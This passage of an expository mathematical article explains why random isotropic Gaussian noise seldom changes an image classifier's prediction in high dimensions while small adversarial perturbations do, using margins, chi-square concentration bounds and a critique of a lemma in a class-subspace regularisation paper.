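# Why random isotropic noise rarely flips a classifier's prediction in high dimensions

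## Classifiers, margins and two kinds of perturbation

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "aeroplane". A common test is to alter the picture slightly and check whether the label stays the same. The result depends heavily on how the tester chooses the alteration. Random noise added independently to every pixel can be plainly visible without changing the label, while a perturbation computed for that particular picture and classifier can change it even when too faint to see.

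Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the two kinds of perturbation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each and pixel values between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly, compared with about 10% expected from guessing. Perturbations computed for a particular network, with a root-mean-square change of only about 0.06 per pixel, reduced that network's accuracy to 0%.

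The noise caused errors on about half the digits. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, call the best vision models of their time "distinctly subhuman" on pictures with Gaussian noise. But a random perturbation has to be many times longer than a chosen one to do similar damage, and this difference needs explaining. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call it the paradox of apparent stability. A classifier is deterministically unstable at a point if some tiny perturbation changes its answer there, and probabilistically stable if random noise is extremely unlikely to do so. Both can hold at once, because a perturbation that changes the answer can exist and still be extremely unlikely to arise at random.

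### Scores, boundaries and margins

Suppose a classifier labels points in the plane "A" to the left of the vertical line $x_1 = 1$ and "B" to the right of it. From the origin, a step of length 1 to the right reaches the line, while a step of length 100 straight up does not change the label. A step of length $r$ at an angle $\theta$ to the horizontal moves the point $r\cos\theta$ to the right, and only that part of the step affects the label.

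Now let $r = 2$, twice the distance to the line, and choose the direction at random. The step crosses the line when it points within 60 degrees of directly right, which covers a third of all directions. In three dimensions, with a plane in place of the line, the same step crosses for a quarter of all directions. These probabilities are too high to call a classifier robust, and they become small only when the number of dimensions is large.

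For the general case, let $D$ be the number of coordinates of the space in which the perturbation is added. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, describe a classifier with $C$ classes as a function that computes $C$ numbers from an input $x$. The number $f_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The decision boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ consists of the points where $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$. A flip is a change of the predicted class under a perturbation. The margin of a point is its distance to the nearest decision boundary at which the prediction changes:

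$$\tau(x) = \min\{\,\|r\| : \text{the prediction at } x + r \text{ differs from the prediction at } x\,\}.$$

Here $\|r\|$ is the ordinary Euclidean length, and a perturbation that lands exactly on the boundary counts as a flip.

If the scores are linear, $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, the margin has a closed form. Let $y$ be the predicted class and $k$ a rival. The gap between their scores is $f_y(x) - f_k(x)$. A step of length $t$ along a unit vector $u$ changes this gap by $t\,(w_y - w_k)\cdot u$, and the gap falls fastest when $u$ points along $w_k - w_y$, at the rate $\|w_y - w_k\|$. Dividing the gap by the rate gives the distance to that boundary, and the nearest rival sets the margin:

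$$\tau(x) = \min_{k \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_k(x)}{\|w_y - w_k\|}.$$

The division matters because multiplying all the weights and offsets by ten makes every score gap ten times larger but leaves the margin unchanged. A large score gap is therefore not evidence of a large margin. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, distinguish the trained classifier's margin from the margin of the true labelling, which is the distance to the nearest input that really belongs to another class. They prove that, for linear classifiers, a correctly classified point has an adversarial example whenever the classifier's margin is smaller than the true margin, because a perturbation can then cross the learned boundary without crossing the true one.

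One can perturb either the pixels (the input space) or the features (the feature space). The features are the internal list of numbers that a neural network computes from the picture, and its last linear layer computes the scores from them. The definitions are the same for both spaces, but $D$, $\tau$ and the noise scale refer to the space being perturbed, so a margin measured in one space doesn't apply in the other.

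### Subspaces and the directions that matter

In the planar example only the horizontal part of the step counted. That part is an orthogonal projection, the shadow of the step on the horizontal axis. In $D$ dimensions a subspace of dimension $m$ is the set of all combinations of $m$ mutually perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_m$. The projection of a vector $v$ onto it is

$$P v = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (u_i \cdot v)\,u_i, \qquad \|Pv\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (u_i \cdot v)^2.$$

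The remainder $v - Pv$ is perpendicular to the subspace, so by Pythagoras $\|v\|^2 = \|Pv\|^2 + \|v - Pv\|^2$. Squared lengths, unlike lengths, add up over perpendicular directions, which is why researchers work with them and call them energies. When $v$ is noise, $\|Pv\|^2$ is the projected noise energy.

A perturbation affects the prediction of a linear classifier with $C$ classes only through its dot products with the differences $w_k - w_y$. There are $C - 1$ of these differences, so they span a subspace of at most $C - 1$ dimensions, and the component of the noise orthogonal to this subspace cannot affect the prediction. With 1,000 classes and images of 150,528 pixel values, the subspace has at most 999 dimensions, so noise in the remaining 149,529 or more has no effect.

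Some training methods try to build such a structure. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, divide the $D$ coordinates of a feature space into $C$ consecutive blocks of $K = \lfloor D/C \rfloor$ coordinates, one block per class, and penalise the network during training for activity outside the correct class's block. Each block then serves as a class subspace. With 512 features and 10 classes, each class gets 51 coordinates and two are left over. They analyse an idealised end state in which each class's weight vector $w_k$ lies inside its own block and a clean feature vector $h$ of class $y$ lies inside the block of $y$. The rival scores are then zero at $h$, and the margin formula reduces to the smallest value of $w_y \cdot h / \|w_y - w_k\|$ over the rival classes $k$.

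### Isotropic noise and its two scales

Isotropic Gaussian noise is a random vector $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_D)$ whose coordinates are independent normal variables with mean zero and the same standard deviation $s$. Its probability density is proportional to $\exp(-\|\delta\|^2 / 2s^2)$, which depends only on the length of $\delta$, so rotating the space leaves the distribution unchanged. The component $u \cdot \delta$ along any fixed unit vector $u$ is also normal with standard deviation $s$, because its variance is $s^2(u_1^2 + \dots + u_D^2) = s^2$.

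The number $s$ is the per-coordinate scale. It governs how grainy a noisy picture looks. The other scale is the total noise energy, the expected squared length of the whole vector:

$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{E}\,\delta_i^2 = D s^2.$$

A typical noise vector has a length near $\sigma = s\sqrt{D}$. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, $D = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$. If $s = 0.1$, a tenth of the range from black to white, the noise vector has a length of about 39. It is this long because the picture has so many coordinates, each of which changes only a little.

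| Space | $D$ | Length $\sigma$ if $s = 0.1$ | Scale $s$ if $\sigma = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary space | 3 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 2.8 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 picture (32 × 32, colour) | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.018 |
| ImageNet-size picture (224 × 224, colour) | 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.0026 |

Most confusion in the subject comes from mixing the two scales, which papers often denote by the same symbol. Ford and colleagues write $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of one coordinate. Samanta and colleagues draw noise with variance $\sigma^2/D$ in each coordinate, so their $\sigma^2$ is the total energy. Carrying "$\sigma = 0.1$" from the first convention to the second on an ImageNet-size picture makes the noise 388 times too short. "The noise stays the same as the dimension grows" is ambiguous for the same reason. If the per-coordinate scale $s$ is fixed, the vector gets longer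 and its component in any one direction keeps its size, whereas if the total length $\sigma$ is fixed, each component shrinks towards zero.

A related mistake is to compare the projected noise energy with the margin $\tau$, which is a length, instead of with $\tau^2$. Samanta and colleagues do this in their statement about random noise, even though they define their margin as a distance. Their inequality cannot be right as stated, because doubling every feature doubles lengths and quadruples energies, so a change of units could make it true or false.

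In real images, noise pushes nearly black or nearly white pixels out of the permitted range. Clipping them back into range makes the noise slightly non-Gaussian, which the theory does not account for.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is the shortest perturbation that flips the prediction, or an approximation to it found by a search procedure called an attack. The margin $\tau$ is the length of the shortest one. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that they could find hardly perceptible adversarial perturbations for every network they studied, and they named the perturbed inputs "adversarial examples". The same networks' tolerance of random noise was unsurprising, and Fawzi and colleagues later treated it as a familiar empirical observation.

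*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation of adversarial examples in neural networks, in 2013. Ford and colleagues date the broader study of attacks on learning systems to 2004, and Petersen and Zech note earlier work on adversarial examples for models other than deep networks. Depth is not the cause, because linear classifiers have the same problem, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out. In the 2013 MNIST measurements, the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy to zero was 0.062 per pixel for a linear classifier with light regularisation and 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. The flat boundary of a linear classifier is therefore a sensible place to begin the theory.

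Given a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest perturbation $r$ such that the classifier assigns $l$ to $x + r$ and all pixel values of $x + r$ stay between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the classifier's loss for the label $l$, and searched for the weight at which the label just changes. An attack of this type gives only an upper bound on $\tau$, since the search may miss a shorter perturbation that also flips the label.

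Some authors use "adversarial example" to mean something other than a flip. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give three definitions, which require the prediction at $x + r$ to differ from the prediction at $x$, from the true label of $x + r$, or from the true label of $x$. The first defines a flip. All three are equivalent if the classifier was right about $x$ and the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows. Under heavy noise they can differ, because a digit that nobody can read no longer has an obvious true label.

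Papers also differ in how they measure perturbation size. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) follow a common CIFAR-10 convention and allow each pixel value to change by at most 8/255. Like $s$, this limit applies per coordinate. If all 3,072 values change by the full amount, the perturbation's Euclidean length is about 1.7. The size of an attack therefore has to be converted to a length before it can be compared with $\tau$ or $\sigma$.

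Fawzi and colleagues study a case between random and chosen perturbations, which they call semi-random. They draw a random subspace of dimension $m$ and look for the shortest perturbation inside it that flips the prediction. When $m = D$, this is the adversarial perturbation. When $m = 1$, the subspace is a random line, and the perturbation's length is the shortest distance along it, in either direction, at which the prediction changes. This measures robustness to noise slightly differently from a typical experiment, where the experimenter fixes $s$ and counts the flips.

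More than a decade of work has not removed adversarial examples, and Salvatore and colleagues judge that neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. Researchers disagree about why margins are so small. One family of explanations also uses high-dimensional geometry: if the data of each class spread smoothly enough over the input space, most points must lie close to a boundary. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested that premise on images at several resolutions and found that real classes are confined to much smaller regions than the theorems assume, although adversarial examples did become easier to construct as resolution rose. They leave open whether geometry or network architecture is responsible. The explanation of robustness to random noise does not depend on the answer, because it takes the margin as given and applies the geometry to the noise, whose distribution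 the experimenter chooses.

That explanation has to establish how much of the noise falls in the directions that matter, and whether this is enough to cross the boundary. The first step is to calculate what share of the noise energy $\sigma^2$ falls in one direction, or in the $K$ directions of a class subspace, and how much that share varies from draw to draw. The second step is to compare the result with the margin, and this comparison depends on the shape of the boundary. For example, suppose the ImageNet-size picture with $s = 0.1$ lies at distance 1 from a single flat boundary. The noise vector is about 39 times as long as the margin, but its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

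## How much of a random vector falls into a subspace

For the ImageNet-size image with a single flat boundary, only one component of the noise mattered. With several classes, or with a class subspace of $K$ dimensions, several directions matter at once, so we calculate the projected noise energy $\|P\delta\|^2$. Its distribution is known exactly for isotropic Gaussian noise.

### The distribution of the projected energy

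Take a $K$-dimensional subspace and mutually perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_K$ that span it. The component $u_i \cdot \delta$ is normal with mean zero and variance $s^2 = \sigma^2/D$. Components along two different vectors are uncorrelated, because

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(u_i \cdot \delta)(u_j \cdot \delta)] = s^2\, u_i \cdot u_j = 0 \qquad (i \neq j).$$

These components are jointly normal, and for jointly normal variables zero correlation implies independence. So $u_i \cdot \delta = s z_i$, where $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1). Adding the squares gives

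$$\|P\delta\|^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{D}\,(z_1^2 + \dots + z_K^2) = \frac{\sigma^2}{D}\,Q_K .$$

Statisticians call the sum $Q_K$ a chi-square variable with $K$ degrees of freedom. A standard normal variable has $\mathbb{E} z^2 = 1$ and $\mathbb{E} z^4 = 3$, so each $z_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance $3 - 1 = 2$. Means add up, and so do variances of independent variables, so $Q_K$ has mean $K$ and variance $2K$. The projected noise energy therefore has

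$$\text{mean } \frac{\sigma^2 K}{D}, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \frac{\sigma^2 \sqrt{2K}}{D}.$$

On average, the subspace receives a fraction $K/D$ of the energy, equal to its share of the dimensions. The standard deviation of the projected energy divided by its mean is $\sqrt{2/K}$, so its relative spread depends only on the number of directions in the subspace.

The running example is a network that distinguishes ten classes in a feature space with $D = 500$ coordinates. Each class has its own block of $K = 50$ coordinates, as in the construction by Samanta and colleagues. The experimenter adds noise to the features with total energy $\sigma^2 = 1$, or a scale of $s = 0.045$ per coordinate. The noise energy in any one block then has mean $50/500 = 0.1$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{100}/500 = 0.02$.

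Setting $K = D$ gives the energy of the whole noise vector, which has mean $\sigma^2$ and a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/D}$. This deviation is 6% in the running example and 0.4% for an ImageNet-size image. In high dimensions, almost every noise vector therefore has length close to $\sigma$, although its direction is random.

### Why the choice of subspace does not matter

The result depends only on the number $K$ of vectors $u_i$, not on their directions, because isotropic noise is rotation invariant. We can rotate the space until the subspace lines up with the first $K$ coordinate axes without changing the noise distribution. The noise energy in a tilted 50-dimensional subspace therefore has the same distribution as the energy in a block of 50 coordinates.

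*StressDream* (2026), a paper on steering video world models (networks that predict future video of a scene), applies this to spatial frequencies. A band of frequencies is a subspace whose axes are sine and cosine waves, each spanning a whole slice of the noise. The energy of standard Gaussian noise in a band is again a chi-square variable, with one degree of freedom for each wave in the band. This distribution no longer holds once an optimiser has adjusted the noise, which may then have excess low-frequency energy and form smooth patterns.

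The calculation requires a subspace chosen independently of the noise $\delta$. The subspace may depend on the network and the picture, since both exist before the experimenter draws the noise. If it could also depend on $\delta$, one could choose the line through $\delta$, which contains all of the noise energy. In the running example, a fixed block of 50 coordinates receives about 10% of the energy, but the 50 coordinates where the noise is largest in magnitude hold about 44%.

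### An exponential bound on large deviations

The mean and standard deviation alone give a weak bound. In the running example, an energy of 0.2 is twice the mean and lies five standard deviations above it. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, limits the probability of such a deviation to $1/25$. Chernoff's method gives a much better bound by using the mean of an exponential function of $Q_K$.

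The method starts from Markov's inequality: a nonnegative random variable with mean $M$ reaches a level $c$ with probability at most $M/c$. For any $t > 0$, the event $Q_K \ge aK$ is the same as the event $e^{tQ_K} \ge e^{taK}$, so

$$\Pr(Q_K \ge aK) \le e^{-taK}\; \mathbb{E}\, e^{tQ_K}.$$

For a single squared normal variable and $t < 1/2$, the mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\, e^{tz^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(1-2t)z^2/2}\, dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-2t}},$$

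because the integrand is a bell curve stretched by the factor $1/\sqrt{1-2t}$. The $K$ terms of $Q_K$ are independent, so their exponentials multiply, and the bound becomes

$$\Pr(Q_K \ge aK) \le \exp\!\left(-taK - \frac{K}{2}\ln(1-2t)\right).$$

This holds for every $t$ between 0 and $1/2$, and the best choice makes the exponent as small as possible. Setting its derivative to zero gives $-aK + K/(1-2t) = 0$, or $t = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1/a)$, which lies in the permitted range whenever $a > 1$. With this value the first term of the exponent is $-\tfrac{K}{2}(a-1)$ and the second is $+\tfrac{K}{2}\ln a$. Hence, for $a > 1$,

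$$\Pr\!\left(\|P\delta\|^2 \ge a\,\frac{\sigma^2 K}{D}\right) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{K}{2}\,(a - 1 - \ln a)\right).$$

The bracket is positive because the logarithm lies below its tangent line $a - 1$ everywhere except at $a = 1$. Because the exponent contains the factor $K$, a given relative excess becomes exponentially less likely as the subspace gains dimensions. Samanta and colleagues derive the same exponent but write it as $D$ times a constant. They can do this because $K/2 = D/2C$ when $C$ classes share the dimensions equally.

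For twice the mean, $a = 2$ and the bracket equals $1 - \ln 2 = 0.307$. With $K = 50$ the bound is $e^{-7.67}$, or about 5 in 10,000. The exact chi-square probability is about 3.5 in 100,000, so the bound is about 13 times too large. If the feature space grows to $D = 5{,}000$ with ten classes and $\sigma = 1$ as before, each block has 500 dimensions. The mean energy in a block is still 0.1, but the bound on the probability of exceeding 0.2 falls to about $5 \times 10^{-34}$.

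These figures are for one block. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of ten blocks exceeds the threshold is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, which is ten times the figure for one block. For $D = 500$, this upper bound is about 0.5%.

Unusually small energies obey a matching bound. Applying Markov's inequality to $e^{-tQ_K}$ instead of $e^{tQ_K}$, and optimising over $t$ in the same way, gives for $0 < a < 1$

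$$\Pr\!\left(\|P\delta\|^2 \le a\,\frac{\sigma^2 K}{D}\right) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{K}{2}\,(a - 1 - \ln a)\right).$$

In the running example, the chance that a given block receives less than half its mean energy, below 0.05, is about 0.1%, within the bound of 0.8%. Nearly every draw therefore puts roughly a tenth of its energy into each of the ten blocks.

### Starting from a tolerated probability

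The Chernoff bound turns a threshold into a probability. Often one wants the reverse: a threshold that the energy exceeds with probability at most $p$. That would mean solving $a - 1 - \ln a = \tfrac{2}{K}\ln(1/p)$ for $a$, which has no solution in elementary functions. Laurent and Massart (2000), in *Adaptive Estimation of a Quadratic Functional by Model Selection*, give an explicit and slightly weaker version, now widely used. In the notation here,

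$$\Pr\!\left(\|P\delta\|^2 \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{D}\left[K + 2\sqrt{K\ln(1/p)} + 2\ln(1/p)\right]\right) \le p,$$

$$\Pr\!\left(\|P\delta\|^2 \le \frac{\sigma^2}{D}\left[K - 2\sqrt{K\ln(1/p)}\right]\right) \le p.$$

Their proof also uses exponential moments. The logarithm of $\mathbb{E}\,e^{t(z^2-1)}$ is $-t - \tfrac12 \ln(1-2t)$, and comparing power series term by term shows that this is at most $t^2/(1-2t)$ for $0 < t < 1/2$. This simpler expression gives a bound that one can invert. The square-root term describes moderate deviations, where $Q_K$ behaves much like a normal variable. The term $2\ln(1/p)$ dominates far from the mean, where the tail of $Q_K$ is heavier than a normal tail. The lower bound has no such term because an energy cannot be negative.

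For the running example and $p = 0.001$, the upper threshold is 0.202. The Chernoff bound gives a probability of 0.0005 at nearly the same level, so the more convenient bound is looser by about a factor of two. Laurent and Massart prove their inequality for weighted sums $\sum_i c_i (z_i^2 - 1)$ with nonnegative weights, where the threshold is $2\sqrt{\ln(1/p)\sum_i c_i^2} + 2\max_i c_i \ln(1/p)$. The inequality therefore also covers noise whose variance differs between directions.

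Laurent and Massart's paper also shows how much the allowance for noise must grow when the subspace is chosen after seeing the noise. They estimate the squared length of a signal observed through Gaussian noise by adding up squared coordinates and subtracting an allowance for the noise energy. If they always keep the first $K$ coordinates and choose only the number $K$ from the data, they set $\ln(1/p)$ in the allowance to $3\ln(K+1)$. If they instead keep the $K$ largest of $D$ coordinates, they set it to $3K(1 + \ln(D/K))$. With $K = 50$ and $D = 500$, these values are about 12 and 495. The second is much larger because the bound must hold for every set of 50 coordinates at once, and there can be up to $(eD/K)^K$ such sets.

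### Random unit vectors and random subspaces

Some experiments fix the length of the perturbation and draw only its direction. The direction of Gaussian noise, $v = \delta/\|\delta\|$, is uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, again because no direction is favoured. The share of its energy that falls into the subspace is

$$\|Pv\|^2 = \frac{\|P\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2}.$$

Its mean is exactly $K/D$, since the $D$ squared coordinates of $v$ all have the same mean and add up to 1. Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, bound its deviations. For $a > 1$ with $aK < D$,

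$$\Pr\!\left(\|Pv\|^2 \ge a\,\frac{K}{D}\right) \le a^{K/2}\left(1 + \frac{(1-a)K}{D-K}\right)^{(D-K)/2} \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{K}{2}(a-1-\ln a)\right),$$

and for $a < 1$ the same two expressions bound the probability that the share is at most $aK/D$.

The ratio looks awkward because numerator and denominator contain the same variables. Dasgupta and Gupta avoid the division by rewriting the event as

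$$D\,(z_1^2 + \dots + z_K^2) - aK\,(z_1^2 + \dots + z_D^2) \ge 0.$$

The left side is a sum of independent terms. The first $K$ squares have the coefficient $D - aK$ and the remaining $D - K$ squares have the coefficient $-aK$. Markov's inequality for the exponential of $t$ times this sum gives

$$\bigl(1 - 2t(D - aK)\bigr)^{-K/2}\,\bigl(1 + 2taK\bigr)^{-(D-K)/2},$$

and minimising over $t$ yields the middle expression of the lemma. The final, simpler form follows from $1 + y \le e^y$, and it is the Chernoff bound for Gaussian noise.

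The middle expression gives a tighter bound. In the running example, it limits the probability that a block receives more than a fifth of the energy to about 1 in 10,000, compared with 5 in 10,000 for Gaussian noise. Fixing the vector's length removes one source of variation, which lowers the standard deviation of the share from 0.020 to 0.019. The difference disappears when $K$ is a small fraction of $D$.

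So far the subspace stood still and the vector was random. In other problems the vector is fixed, such as a difference of two weight vectors, and the subspace is random, as when an attacker may search only a randomly drawn subspace. The distribution is the same. To see this, start with a fixed subspace and its projection $P_0$, and produce a random subspace by turning it with a random rotation $R$. The projection onto the turned subspace is $P = R P_0 R^{\top}$, where $R^{\top}$ is the reverse rotation. For a fixed unit vector $w$,

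$$\|P w\| = \|R P_0 R^{\top} w\| = \|P_0 R^{\top} w\|,$$

because rotating a vector does not change its length. The vector $R^{\top} w$ is a fixed unit vector turned at random, so it is uniformly distributed on the sphere. Projecting $w$ onto the random subspace therefore gives the same distribution of lengths as projecting a random unit vector onto the fixed one.

Dasgupta and Gupta needed this equivalence for the theorem in their title, which concerns random subspaces. It states that one can map $n$ points into a space of only

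$$K \ge \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

dimensions and change every squared distance between them by at most a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. In their proof they project the points onto a random $K$-dimensional subspace and rescale. For small deviations the lemma limits the probability of a share above $(1+\varepsilon)K/D$ to $\exp(-\tfrac{K}{2}(\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3))$, and of a share below $(1-\varepsilon)K/D$ to $\exp(-K\varepsilon^2/4)$. With the stated $K$, each probability is at most $1/n^2$, few enough failures for a union bound over all pairs of points.

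The required $K$ does not depend on the original dimension $D$. In Cannings's (2019) version of the theorem, in *Random projections*, about 18,000 dimensions are enough to preserve the squared distances among 1,000 points from a million-dimensional space to within 10%, with 99% probability. The relative error $\sqrt{2/K}$ for noise in a subspace does not depend on $D$ for the same reason.

Fawzi and colleagues turn the lemma into an interval. With probability at least $1 - 2p$, the share lies between $\beta_1 K/D$ and $\beta_2 K/D$, where

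$$\beta_1 = \max\!\left(\frac{p^{2/K}}{e},\; 1 - \sqrt{2(1 - p^{2/K})}\right), \qquad \beta_2 = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{K}} + \frac{2\ln(1/p)}{K}.$$

The upper factor $\beta_2$ is the Laurent–Massart threshold divided by the mean. When $p = 0.05$, the share has at least a 90% probability of lying between 0.78 and 1.24 times its mean if $K = 250$, and between 0.52 and 1.61 times its mean if $K = 50$. For $K = 1$, the interval is 0.0009 to 10.5 times the mean. Sharper inequalities would narrow it, but even the exact 90% range for one direction in a large space is 0.004 to 3.8 times the mean.

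### One direction, a few directions, a fixed fraction

"Concentration" can mean that a share is small or that it is predictable, and the two do not always occur together. The table shows the projected energy for $\sigma = 1$ and several combinations of $K$ and $D$.

| $K$ | $D$ | Mean energy | Standard deviation | Chernoff bound for twice the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 0.002 | 0.0028 | 0.86 |
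| 1 | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.00028 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.0063 | $5 \times 10^{-34}$ |

In a single direction the energy is $\sigma^2 z^2/D$. Its standard deviation is larger than its mean, so it does not concentrate around the mean. About 8% of draws give less than a hundredth of the mean, and about 5% give more than four times the mean. The energy is still almost always tiny compared with $\sigma^2$. For one direction to receive a tenth of the noise energy in the running example, $|z|$ would have to exceed 7.07, which happens about 1.5 times in a trillion draws. For $K = 1$, the useful facts are therefore that the component's typical size is $\sigma/\sqrt{D}$ and that the normal distribution has a thin tail beyond it.

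If $K$ stays fixed while $D$ grows, the share $K/D$ tends to zero, but the relative fluctuations stay at $\sqrt{2/K}$, which is 20% for $K = 50$. The probability that more than a fixed fraction $c$ of $\sigma^2$ falls into the subspace still vanishes quickly, because the threshold is $a = cD/K$ times the mean and the exponent in the Chernoff bound is close to $-cD/2$ for large $D$. For example, at most $C - 1$ directions matter to a linear classifier with $C$ classes. With 1,000 classes and an ImageNet-size picture, these directions receive at most 0.66% of the noise energy on average.

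If $s$ is fixed instead of $\sigma$, the mean energy in the subspace stays at $Ks^2$ as $D$ grows, so it can be large even when it is a small share of the total. For $s = 0.1$ and 999 directions, the mean is about 10 out of a total of 1,505.

When $K$ is a fixed fraction of $D$, as with class blocks of $K = D/C$ dimensions, the mean share stays at $1/C$ as $D$ grows, while the standard deviation of the energy, $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/(CD)}$, shrinks. With ten classes and $\sigma = 1$, each block receives an energy of $0.1 \pm 0.02$ at $D = 500$ and $0.1 \pm 0.006$ at $D = 5{,}000$. Whether an energy of 0.1 is harmless depends on the margin.

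## From projected noise energy to an unchanged prediction

In the running example, noise with a total energy of 1 puts about 0.1 into each block of 50 feature coordinates. To tell whether this can change the prediction, we need to relate the energy in a block to the distance from a boundary. Samanta and colleagues do this in their work on Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR), the training penalty that gives each class its own block. Their Theorem 4.3 gives a lower bound on the length of noise that can flip the prediction, Corollary 4.4 defines the margin $\tau$ as a length, and Lemma 4.5 bounds the probability that random noise is large enough. The lemma needs two corrections, after which it needs fewer premises.

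### The premises

The argument concerns the last linear layer of a network. It has four premises:

1. The clean feature vector $h$ of a picture of class $y$ lies entirely inside the block of class $y$.
2. The weight vector $w_k$ of each class lies entirely inside the block of class $k$, and the score of class $k$ is $w_k \cdot h$, without an offset.
3. The experimenter adds isotropic Gaussian noise $\delta$, with variance $\sigma^2/D$ per coordinate, to the features.
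4. The number of classes $C$ stays fixed while $D$ grows, and so do $\sigma$ and $\tau$. Each block has $K = D/C$ coordinates.

Because different blocks have no coordinates in common, the first two premises make all rival scores zero before the noise arrives.

Real networks meet these premises only in part. The CCAR penalty discourages activity outside the correct block but does not prevent it. In the network trained on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of pictures, about 28% of the feature coordinates were inactive for a typical picture. If activity were fully confined to one of 100 equal blocks, 99% would be inactive. The experiments also added noise to the pictures, and a network can pass pixel noise on to its features unevenly. There must also be at least as many features as classes. The ResNet-18 used in these experiments has 512 features, enough for five per class with 100 classes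 but less than one per class with 1,000.

The running example meets all four premises. Let every weight vector have length 1, and let $h$ point along $w_y$ with length 0.894. The true class then has a score of 0.894, and each of the nine rivals has a score of 0. Since $w_k$ and $w_y$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $w_k - w_y$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the margin is $\tau = 0.894/\sqrt{2} = 0.632$ and $\tau^2 = 0.4$. The noise vector has a typical length of 1, which is greater than the length of the feature vector $h$.

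### From a flip to a minimum noise length

Class $k$ overtakes class $y$ when $w_k \cdot (h + \delta) \ge w_y \cdot (h + \delta)$. Since $w_k \cdot h = 0$, this is the same as

$$(w_k - w_y)\cdot \delta \;\ge\; w_y \cdot h .$$

So the noise has to close the whole score gap, by raising the rival's score, lowering the true class's score, or both.

Let $P_k\delta$ be the part of the noise in the block of class $k$. Because $w_k$ lies inside that block, $w_k\cdot\delta = w_k \cdot P_k\delta$, and likewise for $y$. The condition becomes

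$$w_k \cdot P_k\delta \;\ge\; w_y\cdot h + w_y\cdot P_y\delta .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The left side is therefore at most $\|w_k\|\,\|P_k\delta\|$, and dividing by $\|w_k\|$ gives Theorem 4.3:

$$\|P_k\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{w_y\cdot h + w_y\cdot P_y\delta}{\|w_k\|} .$$

The theorem holds for any perturbation, random or chosen. Probability enters with Lemma 4.5, which bounds the noise energy in the rival's block:

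$$\Pr\!\left(\|P_k\delta\|^2 \ge \tau\right) \le \exp(-D\,\mathcal{A}).$$

The lemma leaves the positive constant $\mathcal{A}$ unspecified, but the proof in the appendix supplies it. Let $a = C\tau/\sigma^2$ be the ratio of the threshold $\tau$ to the mean energy in the block, $\sigma^2/C$. If $a > 1$, then

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{a - 1 - \ln a}{2C}.$$

With this constant, the lemma is the Chernoff bound derived earlier, with $K = D/C$. The lemma is correct as a statement about chi-square variables for any positive $\tau$, but problems arise when $\tau$ is the margin.

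### Comparing an energy with the square of the margin

The lemma compares the margin $\tau$, which is a length, with the projected noise energy $\|P_k\delta\|^2$, which is a squared length. Since $\|P_k\delta\| \ge \tau$ is equivalent to $\|P_k\delta\|^2 \ge \tau^2$, the lemma should have $\tau^2$ in place of $\tau$.

This can go badly wrong when the network computes features in small units. For example, the margin could be 0.001 and the per-coordinate noise scale $s = 0.001$, with $D = 500$ and $C = 10$ as before. The component of the noise towards the nearest boundary then exceeds the margin whenever it is more than one standard deviation above zero, which happens in 16% of draws. The total energy is $\sigma^2 = 500 \times 0.001^2 = 0.0005$. If $\tau$ is taken as the margin, then $C\tau/\sigma^2 = 20$, which comfortably satisfies the lemma's condition, and the lemma's bound is about $10^{-174}$.

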